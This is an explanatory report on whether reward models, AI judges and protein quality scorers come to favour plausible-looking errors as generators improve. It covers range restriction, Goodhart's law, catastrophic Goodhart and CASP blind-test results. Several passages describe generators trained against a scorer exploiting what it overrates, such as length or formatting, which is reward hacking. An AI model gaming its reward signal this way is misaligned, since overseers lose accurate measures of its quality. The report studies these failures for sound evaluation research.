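# Do learned scorers that judge one output at a time come to favour plausible-looking errors as generators improve?

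## What a single-output scorer is and what drift would mean

A learned scorer is a program trained to rate the outputs of another program, the generator. Developers use one when a generator produces more than people can check. For example, a language model can write dozens of answers to one question, and a protein structure predictor can propose thousands of shapes for one protein. The ratings determine which output reaches the user, or which behaviour further training strengthens. A single-output scorer rates an output using only that output and its prompt, without a correct answer or another output to compare it with.

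In one example from *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model (a network that gives each answer a number). A plain, correct sentence on how the cat illustrates quantum superposition received 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. A system that kept the top-rated answer would have shown the user this longer, wrong answer.

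That is one scorer at one point in time, but this report is about change over time. A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may look more like good work. They may appear in fluent, confident prose or in a protein with normal bond lengths and a neatly packed core. The question is whether a scorer that relies partly on this surface plausibility gets worse at telling right from wrong as generators improve, and whether it ends up ranking well-formed errors above accurate outputs. The answer depends heavily on what the scorer learned to predict and which measure of accuracy one uses.

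### How the scorers learn

A reward model learns from comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of such pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Developers add a small output layer to a language model, so that the network reads a prompt with one answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

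P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The training loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Pairs are used only during training, after which the network scores one answer at a time.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no probability. A reward of 4.66 therefore means nothing by itself. The formula converts the 0.18 gap between the long wrong answer and the short right one into a 54% chance that a judge would prefer the wrong one.

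The formula has no term for truth either. The network learns to predict which answer people choose, and people choose partly by form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used collection of training pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Those answers may often have been better, but a network trained on these choices can learn to reward the list itself. The paper also studies length, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. In its jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which adds no information.

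A variant called the outcome reward model learns from "correct" or "incorrect" labels instead of human choices. Training then depends on whether the answer is right, at least for tasks with checkable answers. But the label covers only the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer still counts as correct.

An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, often with no special training for the job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form, in which a prompt gives the judge a question and one answer and asks for a score. Such a judge can draw on its own knowledge of the subject, but it does not always do so when grading. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when asked separately, but misjudged it when shown other models' answers.

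Protein scorers have a different target, the accuracy of a predicted three-dimensional structure. An experiment may reveal the real structure months later or never, so biologists who want to use a prediction need to know how far to trust it in the meantime. Developers therefore train a network to estimate accuracy from the structure, using predictions whose accuracy they can already measure. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, DeepUMQAS, which estimates overall accuracy from the amino-acid sequence, the geometry of the proposed structure and some statistical features. Its developers wanted the scorer to be independent of structure predictors, so they deliberately left out evolutionary data on related proteins, which the predictors rely on.

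A protein scorer learns from measured accuracy rather than from someone's preferences, as the usual reward model does. So if a protein scorer comes to favour well-formed errors, annotators' taste cannot be the reason. More likely, protein-like geometry and accuracy were correlated in its training data but later stopped being correlated.

### What a scorer gets to see

A judge can score one output alone, or read two answers side by side and name the better. Zheng and colleagues noted early on that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while separate grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that rubric-based grading and feedback to students need an absolute score for a single piece of work.

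A judge can do much worse when it sees only one answer at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. Its separate grades tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers. When the same model compared the two answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%, and it captured 61.2% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21.1%, so it could evidently see differences that did not show up in its separate grades. About 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates the result.

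Consensus scoring uses the whole candidate pool, meaning all the outputs for one question or one protein. It rates output i by its average similarity to the others:

C(i) = (1/N) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other output j

Here N is the number of other outputs and s(i, j) is the similarity of outputs i and j. The formula scores an output by its agreement with the others and has no term for whether it looks right. This works when correct outputs resemble one another more than wrong ones do. If most of the pool shares an error, outputs with that error score highest.

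A consensus score depends on the pool as well as the output, so changing the pool can show whether a method is a consensus scorer or a single-output scorer. Kwon, Won and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of protein model structure accuracy estimation in CASP14*, used this test at CASP, the field's recurring blind contest. The organisers released 20 structures per protein, then a larger set of up to 150, and checked whether a method's score for the same structure changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that test, 46 of 70 methods were single-output scorers (protein researchers say "single-model methods") and 24 used the pool.

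A reference-generating scorer (a "quasi-single-model method" in protein work) produces its own solutions and measures how closely the output resembles them, so it needs no outside pool. StrMQA, another CASP16 method that Fadini and Adiyaman's team describe, predicts five reference structures for a protein and feeds the output's similarities to them into another model, along with other evidence. An AI judge that solved a problem before grading someone else's solution would be a close counterpart. The weakness of this approach is that a scorer whose own solutions are wrong will mark down a correct output for differing from them.

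The boundary around single-output scorers is not sharp. GraphCPLMQA2L, which the CASP16 report lists as a single-model method, predicts a reference structure inside its own network and uses it as a geometric constraint. It still counts as a single-output scorer because it uses no information from the other candidates.

### Measuring whether a scorer is right

To test a scorer, one needs the true quality of each output. For language models this may be a correct or incorrect final answer, or a human rating. Protein researchers compare the predicted structure with the experimental one, mostly by these measures:

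- **GDT-TS** lays one structure over the other and averages the shares of residues (the protein's building blocks) that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions.
- **TM-score** also overlays the structures, but gives small deviations more weight than large ones, corrects for the protein's length and runs from 0 to 1.
- **lDDT** needs no overlay, and checks how well the predicted structure reproduces the distances between neighbouring atoms.

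A protein with two correct halves at the wrong angle to each other can have a high lDDT and a poor GDT-TS. Kwon and colleagues observed that single-output scorers compared better with methods that use the pool when estimating lDDT than when estimating GDT-TS.

Correlation then measures how closely scores follow true quality over a set of outputs, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Selection loss, as Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, define it, is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the scorer ranks first. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a scorer approves, and it requires a pass mark. These numbers can disagree badly. Take an invented pool of four candidates and two scorers:

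| Candidate | True quality | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Scorer X ranks the best candidate first, so its selection loss is zero, even though its correlation with true quality is about −0.02. Scorer Y has a correlation of 0.97 but ranks B first, for a loss of 0.10. If C and D count as wrong and the pass mark is 0.55, Scorer X passes both of them and rejects B, which is a good candidate. Scorer Y passes one of the two wrong candidates.

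At CASP16, the single-output scorer EnQA behaved much like scorer X on H1204, a hard target involving a nanobody (a small antibody fragment). It ranked the best structure first, for a loss of 0, but its correlation was −0.01. GATE, a method from the same group that also uses similarities within the pool, had a loss of 0.284 on that target.

Correlation can also mislead in the other direction when researchers compute it over many prompts at once. Landesberg's main test covered 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and used a score released with the data as the reference for true quality. The judge's correlation with this reference score was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but knowing that one prompt draws better answers than another does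 not help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers with the judge achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

A false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, instead reports the share of judges' errors that were acceptances of incorrect answers, which was 60 to 65% for its three best judges. Neither figure can be calculated from the other alone. The result is consistent with earlier work, described in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. A false acceptance rate is harder to define for a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only differences between scores and supplies no natural pass mark.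 Liu and colleagues instead count how often the correct answer outscores the wrong one.

### What would count as drift

A frozen scorer is one that its developers leave unchanged while newer generators replace older ones. Barring random variation in how it runs, the same prompt and output will get the same score next year. But the outputs it scores change, which changes its measured accuracy. "Drift" can then mean that the scorer's correlation with true quality falls, that its selection loss rises, or that it approves a larger share of well-formed errors. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

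Falling correlation is the weakest sign of trouble. If a newer generator replaced the pool in the table with candidates of quality 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, correlation would tend to fall because the candidates differ so little (range restriction), but even the worst choice would lower quality by only 0.03. Rising selection loss is more serious because users get worse outputs than the best available in the pool, but it doesn't establish whether good form misled the scorer.

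The claim in this report's title is about false acceptance, the rate at which a scorer approves wrong answers. A scorer may still rank the correct answer first while approving more of the wrong answers below it. Someone who takes only the top answer would not notice, but the change would matter to someone who uses the score as a pass mark, to filter training data or to vouch for a single answer. The rate can also rise while fewer errors get through. If an old generator gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the scorer passes a quarter of those, 10 errors get through. If a new generator gets 10 in 100 wrong and the scorer passes half of those, 5 get through. The Schrödinger example shows a preference for longer answers at one date, which does not establish drift in any of these senses. Drift would require the same scorer to do worse on the errors of newer generators than on those of older ones.

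Inputs can also change because a generator trains against the scorer's ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from the starting model's answers and then has to score a model that moves further from the starting model with every update. This training pushes the generator towards whatever the scorer overrates, which switching to a better generator does not do by itself.

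Even so, a frozen scorer does not necessarily fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated its judge-based reward once, on answers from four other language models, then used it unchanged to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy during that training.

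## Why a fixed scorer could lose accuracy when outputs improve

Better outputs can lower a frozen scorer's measured accuracy in several ways. The outputs may become so alike that there is little difference to rank. Well-formed outputs may no longer be more likely to be correct, or the remaining errors may be of a kind the training data didn't include. Selecting outputs by score adds another problem, because it also favours outputs that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. These mechanisms can operate together, but they would produce different patterns in test results.

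### Outputs that differ too little to rank

Range restriction requires no fault in the scorer. Let r be its correlation with true quality on the old outputs, and let u be the new spread of true quality (its standard deviation) divided by the old spread. If the scorer's errors stay the same size, the new correlation is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) into a part due to quality and a part due to error. With r = 0.70, quality accounts for 0.49 of the variance and error for the other 0.51. If the spread of quality shrinks to 0.3 of its old value, the quality part becomes 0.49 × 0.09, or about 0.044, while the error part stays at 0.51. Quality then accounts for only 8% of the variance, and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, falls to about 0.28. Someone who looked only at correlations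 would think the scorer had become nearly useless, although its errors are no larger than before.

Psychologists know this effect from admissions tests. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, SAT scores are about half as widely spread (u = 0.51) and the correlation is only 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

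The calculation also works in reverse. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, a help page for statistical software, gives the formula for estimating the correlation in a full group from the correlation in a narrower one. An evaluator could apply it to the correlation measured on a new generator's outputs. If the corrected correlation were close to the old one, range restriction would be enough to explain the fall in correlation.

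That inference depends on two assumptions. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) states them both. Scores must follow quality along a straight line, and the scatter around that line must be equally wide at every level of quality. A real scorer may break the second assumption. It may easily tell a tangled protein from a folded one but struggle to tell a good structure from an excellent one. Its correlation with quality would then fall further than the formula predicts, and the extra fall would be a real loss of accuracy.

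CASP10, held in 2012, came close to an experiment on range restriction. As in CASP14, structures were released in two stages. The small first set covered a wide range of quality, while the larger second set held the structures that a simple consensus method had rated highest. *Designing and evaluating the MULTICOM protein local and global model quality prediction* (Cao, Wang and Cheng, 2014) reports that the average correlation of the single-output scorer MULTICOM-CLUSTER fell from 0.51 on the first set to 0.34 on the second, although its selection loss did not rise (0.073, then 0.068). The correlation of a plain consensus scorer also fell, from 0.64 to 0.51, so judging outputs one at a time cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the sets differed in size as well as in spread. Still, *On the Importance of the Distance Measures* notes that the second sets were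 usually harder to rank in this contest, which had 37 participating groups.

Better outputs can make some of a scorer's estimates more accurate. In *Benchmarking Deep Networks for Predicting Residue-Specific Quality of Individual Protein Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2016) compared ten single-output scorers on two sets of CASP11 structures, 20 of evenly spread quality and the best 150. Every scorer's ratings of whole structures correlated less well with true quality on the best 150, but its estimates of the error at each residue were more accurate. They suggest the residue estimates improved because most of the scorers tended to predict errors below 5 ångströms whatever the structure, and most errors in the better structures really were that small.

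### Good form without correctness

Now suppose that the spread of quality stays the same, but form becomes a worse guide to it. Take an invented scorer:

score = 0.5 × correctness + 1.0 × form

Form and correctness each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, the score correlates with correctness at (0.5 + ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ), which is about 0.91 when ρ is 0.8. Relying heavily on form lowers accuracy only slightly in such data, so training on it does little to reduce that reliance. If form and correctness become unrelated, the same scorer's correlation with correctness drops to about 0.45. Correcting for range would not remove this loss of accuracy.

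Even with a correlation of 0.45, the scorer gives correct outputs higher scores on average. It would favour incorrect ones only if ρ fell below −0.5, so that better-formed outputs were usually less correct. Filtering can cause this. Zimmermann and his co-authors simulated 1,000 applicants with two unrelated merits and admitted the top 20% by the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the merits correlated at −0.71, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other. If a developer filtered outputs by an equally weighted sum of form and correctness, the invented scorer would correlate with correctness at about −0.29 among the remaining outputs, and would tend to rank well-formed errors above accurate outputs.

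Form and correctness often go together because they share a cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two school tests whose scores correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the correlation is likely to fall. A weak language model's clumsy writing and bad reasoning may likewise share a cause, and extra training on style could improve the writing without improving the reasoning.

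In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the AI judges they tested became worse at catching errors as generators got stronger. They used 15 language models both as generators and as judges, and had each judge reason about a solution before declaring it correct or incorrect. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, though shared ancestry between the two Qwen models might explain part of that gap. A separate model also detected fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in the stronger generators' solutions. When these generators went wrong, they tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

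Predicted protein structures can also have sound parts in a wrong arrangement. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* examines the confidence scores that AlphaFold2, DeepMind's structure predictor, gives its own structures. It cites one group's report that up to a third of structures with a predicted TM-score above 0.8 had the wrong orientation between domains, the compact units that make up a larger protein. Because these scores come from the generator itself, the report shows only that a structure can have both high confidence and a wrong overall shape.

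Better form can also make ranking easier. If every output is equally well formed, form adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect the order. If form and correctness are unrelated, the invented scorer's correlation with correctness rises from 0.45 to 0.89 when the spread of form shrinks to a quarter of its original value, and to 1 when the spread disappears. The correlation depends on how much form varies relative to correctness, so it stays at 0.45 if both spreads shrink by the same factor.

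When all outputs improve equally in form, a fixed pass mark can let more wrong answers through even though the ranking is unchanged. Suppose the scorer passes anything above 0.5. A wrong answer with correctness −1 and average form scores −0.5 and fails. If all outputs improve in form by 1.5, it scores 1.0 and passes. Zhou's judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so their rising false acceptance rates could reflect such a shift and do not prove that the judges had become worse at ranking.

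### Errors missing from the training data

A scorer learns from its training examples which features indicate an error. If most wrong answers from older generators contradict themselves, the scorer can do well in training by detecting contradictions, without learning to detect a missed case in an otherwise consistent argument. When contradictions become rare, it has little basis for identifying wrong answers. This problem differs from giving form too much weight, because a scorer that ignored form entirely could still be unable to detect the new errors.

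Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general problem as prediction outside the sample. A simple curve may fit the observed range well but be very inaccurate beyond it. Suppose true quality depends on some feature x as x − 0.05x², but the scorer was trained only on values of x between 0 and 2 and learned to score outputs as x. Its error in that range is at most 0.2. At x = 15, it scores an output 15 when its true quality is 3.75, and ranks it above an output with x = 8, whose true quality is 4.8.

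The inputs to protein scorers have changed a lot. *3D-equivariant graph neural networks for protein model quality assessment* reports an average lDDT of 0.80 in a test set of AlphaFold2 structures, with about 80% of them above 0.7. Average quality was much higher than in the paper's test sets from CASP and CAMEO, another protein prediction benchmark. A scorer trained mainly on poorer structures has had fewer examples of the faults that remain in good ones, so it could fail on them, but we would need a test to know whether it does.

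Unfamiliar inputs might instead make a scorer too strict, so that it marks down correct outputs because they look unlike the correct ones it was trained on. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test with artificially corrupted answers in which one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. If an old scorer rejected more and more correct answers from new generators, its judgements would be drifting towards strictness rather than towards favouring plausible-looking errors.

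Gupta and Joshi also point out that nearly all published error rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs rather than on outputs from a generator in training. They cite a frozen process reward model (a scorer that rates individual steps of reasoning) that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. The drop could be due to unfamiliar inputs or to the generator learning to exploit the scorer.

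### Selection by score

Goodhart's law covers what happens when people optimise for a measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways this can happen into four types:

- **Regressional:** the measure is goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise.
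- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure, or on something that affects it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another party with different aims exploits the measure.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest recruits tend to be less exceptional as players than they are in height. The same thing happens in best-of-n selection, where a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is error. With n = 4, the winner's expected quality is 0.73 standard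 deviations above the mean, while the best output in the pool averages 1.03. With n = 100, the figures are 1.77 and 2.51. The gap between the two, which is the expected selection loss, grows from 0.30 to 0.73, even though the scorer is the same and the user gets a better output than with n = 4.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional error is the easiest type to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. In the example, this means halving every score, which corrects the estimates of quality but leaves the same output ranked first.

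*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal type. Longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but if the reward model learns to reward length itself, selection can produce longer answers that are no better. The extremal type is the problem of unfamiliar inputs again, except that here selection produces the unfamiliar outputs.

The point at which selection stops helping depends on the scorer's largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They study generators trained to raise U, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep outputs close to those on which the scorer is reliable. It uses KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the outputs have changed.

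The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If they are, a generator can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from its starting distribution. For example, it could produce outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 attempts, which would add at least 10 to the average score while barely changing the generator's behaviour. If true quality is light-tailed (the chance of extreme values falls quickly), such a small change cannot raise average quality much. The average score can therefore grow without limit while average quality stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

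If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets expected quality grow without bound. The paper proves similar results for a system that accepts only outputs above a threshold and keeps raising it. These reassuring results depend on errors being independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably untrue of real reward models. The bad result for training with a penalty holds even without independence.

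One of their examples shows why it matters whether a scorer's errors are independent of output quality. The scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs, noisy for middling ones, and right on average at every level of quality. Extremely high scores then go mostly to middling outputs that the scorer has greatly overrated, so raising the threshold never reliably selects outstanding ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Earlier experiments still found that true quality fell as optimisation continued, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality. The scorer's preference for form would be one source of this dependence.

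El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure is critical. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The catastrophic result requires a score that can grow without limit, so it does not apply to a judge that grades from 0 to 100 or a protein scorer that stays between 0 and 1, but selection can still favour errors within those bounds.

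### Why checking might keep up

The main argument against expecting drift is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is correct. Zhou and colleagues give factoring and convex optimisation as examples. In convex optimisation, a second set of numbers can be used to prove that a proposed solution is the best possible. For tasks like these, a checker can be less capable than the generator, and polished presentation doesn't help a wrong answer pass.

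Developers can also replace the judge. Across all problems, Zhou's team found that models better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. Correct answers were also easier to judge when they came from stronger generators, with judges accepting a larger share of them. If the same advances produce better generators and better judges, a developer who upgrades both may see no loss of accuracy, and drift would mostly result from keeping an old scorer.

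Judges were weakest on hard problems, where balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics as judges became more capable, and hardly improved in the other subjects. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a judge also shrank when the generators were strong. These judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which removes most of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. On hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

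*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that checking is not always easier than producing. Some false claims are easy to catch because they break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or conflict with cited evidence, a formal specification or a well-indexed fact. No comparable test can confirm a protein's fold from its coordinates alone, because impossible geometry can rule a structure out but good geometry cannot prove that the protein takes that shape. The argument that checking is easier than producing is therefore stronger when a scorer can run an actual test than when it must judge an output by its resemblance to past work.

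### Telling the mechanisms apart

Retraining an old scorer on new errors is a useful test, but if its accuracy recovered, the cause would still be unclear. The new data could teach the scorer to recognise unfamiliar errors, to give less weight to form, or both. A better design first compares the scorer's accuracy on old and new kinds of error that are equally well formed.

| Mechanism | Predicted pattern | Test |
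|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | Correlation falls for single-output and consensus scorers alike, but the scorer's errors do not grow | Compare old and new outputs over the same spread of quality |
| Form parts from correctness | Well-formed errors gain in score | Change only the form of an output and see whether its score moves; measure how form and correctness correlate in old and new pools |
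| Unfamiliar errors | Accuracy falls as outputs become less like the training data, through false approvals or false rejections | Compare old and new errors of equal form, then retrain on the new ones |
| Selection pressure | Scores overstate the quality of chosen outputs by more as selection gets stricter | Compare chosen outputs with random draws; compare equally capable generators trained with and without the scorer |

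## Blind tests of protein scorers, 2012 to 2024

CASP has tested protein scorers every two years since 2006. Predicted structures have improved greatly in that time, so if better generators make single-output scorers fail, CASP's results should show some sign of it.

### How CASP tests a scorer

CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes the procedure. The organisers ask experimentalists for proteins whose structures will soon become public, and release only the amino-acid sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures, and scorers rate them before the experimental structures are published. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they assess, then compare the ratings with the measured accuracy of the predictions.

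Because the tests are blind, developers cannot tune a scorer to the answers. But groups can enter new or retrained scorers in each round of CASP, so good results on new structures show that current scorers work on the output of current generators. An older scorer might have failed on the same structures.

The assessors mostly report correlation, selection loss and AUC, which is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen good structure above a randomly chosen worse one (guessing gives 0.5). They do not report how often a scorer approves a wrong structure, which would directly test for drift towards plausible-looking errors. The closest substitute is a 2020 test of whether scorers can find the wrong parts of a structure.

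### Single proteins, 2012 to 2020

In 2012 consensus scoring was clearly better than single-output scoring on most proteins, in both the small, varied sets of CASP10 structures and the larger, more uniform ones. Cao and colleagues found the reverse on six hard proteins for which predictors had no known related structure to use as a template. On the larger sets for these six, the team's two single-output scorers had an average correlation of 0.39 with true quality, compared with 0.08 for plain consensus. For one of the six, T0741, the largest group of similar structures was among the worst in the pool, and plain consensus had a correlation of −0.61 on the smaller set.

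Some consensus methods did better on these proteins. Pcons, for example, averaged 0.32. There were also only six proteins, and Cao and colleagues advise caution because nearly all the structures were poor.

Across all the proteins, the accuracy of the consensus scorers depended on how good the largest group of similar structures was compared with the rest of the pool. The accuracy of the single-output scorers hardly depended on this. In later rounds, better predictors are likely to produce more pools with a large group of good structures, which could widen the lead of consensus scoring even if single-output scorers are as accurate as before.

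In a small experiment, Cao and colleagues also tested whether differences in form affect ModelEvaluator, a single-output scorer that is supposed to rate only a protein's backbone. Structure predictors use different programs to place side chains, the parts of each residue that branch off the backbone. When the team rebuilt every structure's side chains with one program, the average correlation between ModelEvaluator's scores and true quality rose. The gain was statistically significant on the larger sets (p = 0.02) but not on the smaller ones (p = 0.18), and the change in selection loss was not significant on either. Differences in side-chain software had probably been affecting scores that were meant to ignore them, so making the structures more alike in form made them easier to rank.

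By CASP12, in 2016, the best single-output scorers had become useful for choosing among structures. Their picks from the pool were better than the structures of all but three of the competing predictors. According to Kwon and colleagues, who assessed the following round, a consensus method was still the best at choosing structures at CASP13, in 2018, but the single-output scorer VoroMQA-A was the best at finding wrong regions within a structure.

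To measure progress across these rounds, Kwon's team compared the best single-output scorers with GOAP, a fixed statistical formula that rates the distances and orientations between atoms. The best scorers beat GOAP in all three rounds from CASP12 to CASP14. Measured by lDDT loss, their advantage did not grow at CASP13 but did noticeably at CASP14. Because GOAP is effectively a frozen scorer, its own losses over the three rounds would be valuable evidence about drift. But the comparison is a ratio of GOAP's loss to the best scorer's loss, which would rise either if the new scorers had improved or if GOAP had done worse on the newer structures.

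CASP14, in 2020, was the high point for single-output scoring. Two single-output scorers from the Baker group beat every consensus method at picking the best structure. The structure that BAKER-experimental ranked first was on average 8.4 GDT-TS points below the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 100. BAKER-ROSETTASERVER's first choice was on average 4.0 lDDT points below the best. Plain consensus was about average among the entrants at picking structures, but it gave the most accurate estimates of GDT-TS, with a mean error of about 6.8 points.

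The scorers were much worse at finding errors inside a structure. The assessors looked for stretches of at least three consecutive residues that lay more than 3.8 ångströms from their true positions, in structures that were at least moderately accurate overall. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged regions that really were wrong with the share of wrong regions that the scorer flagged. The results were:

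- 0.24 for the best consensus method, Yang_TBM
- 0.19 for the best single-output scorer, BAKER-ROSETTASERVER
- 0.17 for a naive baseline that only measures how far along the chain a residue is from the nearest helix or strand

These figures are slightly generous because the assessors set each group's cut-off at the value that gave it the highest F1. The best single-output scorer could pick a good structure from a pool but was hardly better than a rule of thumb at locating that structure's faults. This fits the idea that errors in otherwise sound structures are hard to see. But the best consensus method also missed most of them, so judging one output at a time cannot be the only reason they were missed. A single round also does not show whether the problem was getting worse.

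AlphaFold2 also transformed structure prediction in CASP14, but the scorers never rated its structures. They received structures only from automatic servers, which had three days to respond, and DeepMind had entered AlphaFold2 as a human group, which had three weeks. In a separate exercise on COVID-19 proteins, scorers did rate structures from a different version of AlphaFold, one blind and three retrospectively. The Baker group's scorer again did best, but four proteins are too few to support a firm conclusion. The strongest result for single-output scorers therefore comes from structures produced by the generation of predictors just before AlphaFold2, the biggest improvement.

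### Complexes of several chains: CASP15

After 2020 the contest's scoring tasks moved to complexes, which are two or more protein chains bound together. A scorer now has to judge how the chains fit together as well as how each one folds, and a complex can have well-folded chains in the wrong arrangement.

Liu, Neupane and Cheng (2025), in *Estimating protein complex model accuracy using graph transformers and pairwise similarity graphs*, compared many scorers on 41 complexes from CASP15, held in 2022, with an average of 270 structures for each. The paper introduces GATE, a method that combines single-output scores with similarities within the pool. For the other scorers it gives these averages, with TM-score as the measure of true quality:

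| Scorer | What it uses | Correlation | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise similarity (plain consensus) | The whole pool | 0.73 | 0.141 |
| GCPNet-EMA | One structure | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| AlphaFold's pLDDT (its own estimate of lDDT) | The generator's confidence | 0.26 | 0.179 |
| VoroIF-GNN, overall score | One structure | 0.20 | 0.209 |
| DProQA | One structure | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| VoroIF-GNN, averaged over residues | One structure | 0.13 | 0.174 |
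| VoroMQA-dark | One structure | 0.03 | 0.127 |

Except for plain consensus, the scores include a correction for length, so that a structure with missing parts gets a lower rating.

The losses suggest that single-output scoring had not collapsed on complexes, despite its poor correlations. VoroMQA-dark's scores barely correlated with true quality, yet the structures it ranked first were on average slightly better than those chosen by plain consensus. The same happened when Liu and colleagues measured quality at the interface between chains using DockQ. VoroMQA-dark had a correlation of −0.07 and a loss of 0.219, while plain consensus had a correlation of 0.51 and a loss of 0.265.

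A scorer with no correlation may still choose well because it gives the best structures high scores but ranks the rest almost at random, much like Scorer X in the invented example earlier. Alternatively, its correlation may be strongly positive for some complexes and negative for others, so that the two cancel in the average. A curved relation alone would not explain the result, because the rank correlation, which does not require a straight line, was also close to zero (0.004). VoroMQA-dark's AUC for separating the top quarter of structures from the others was 0.56, only a little better than guessing.

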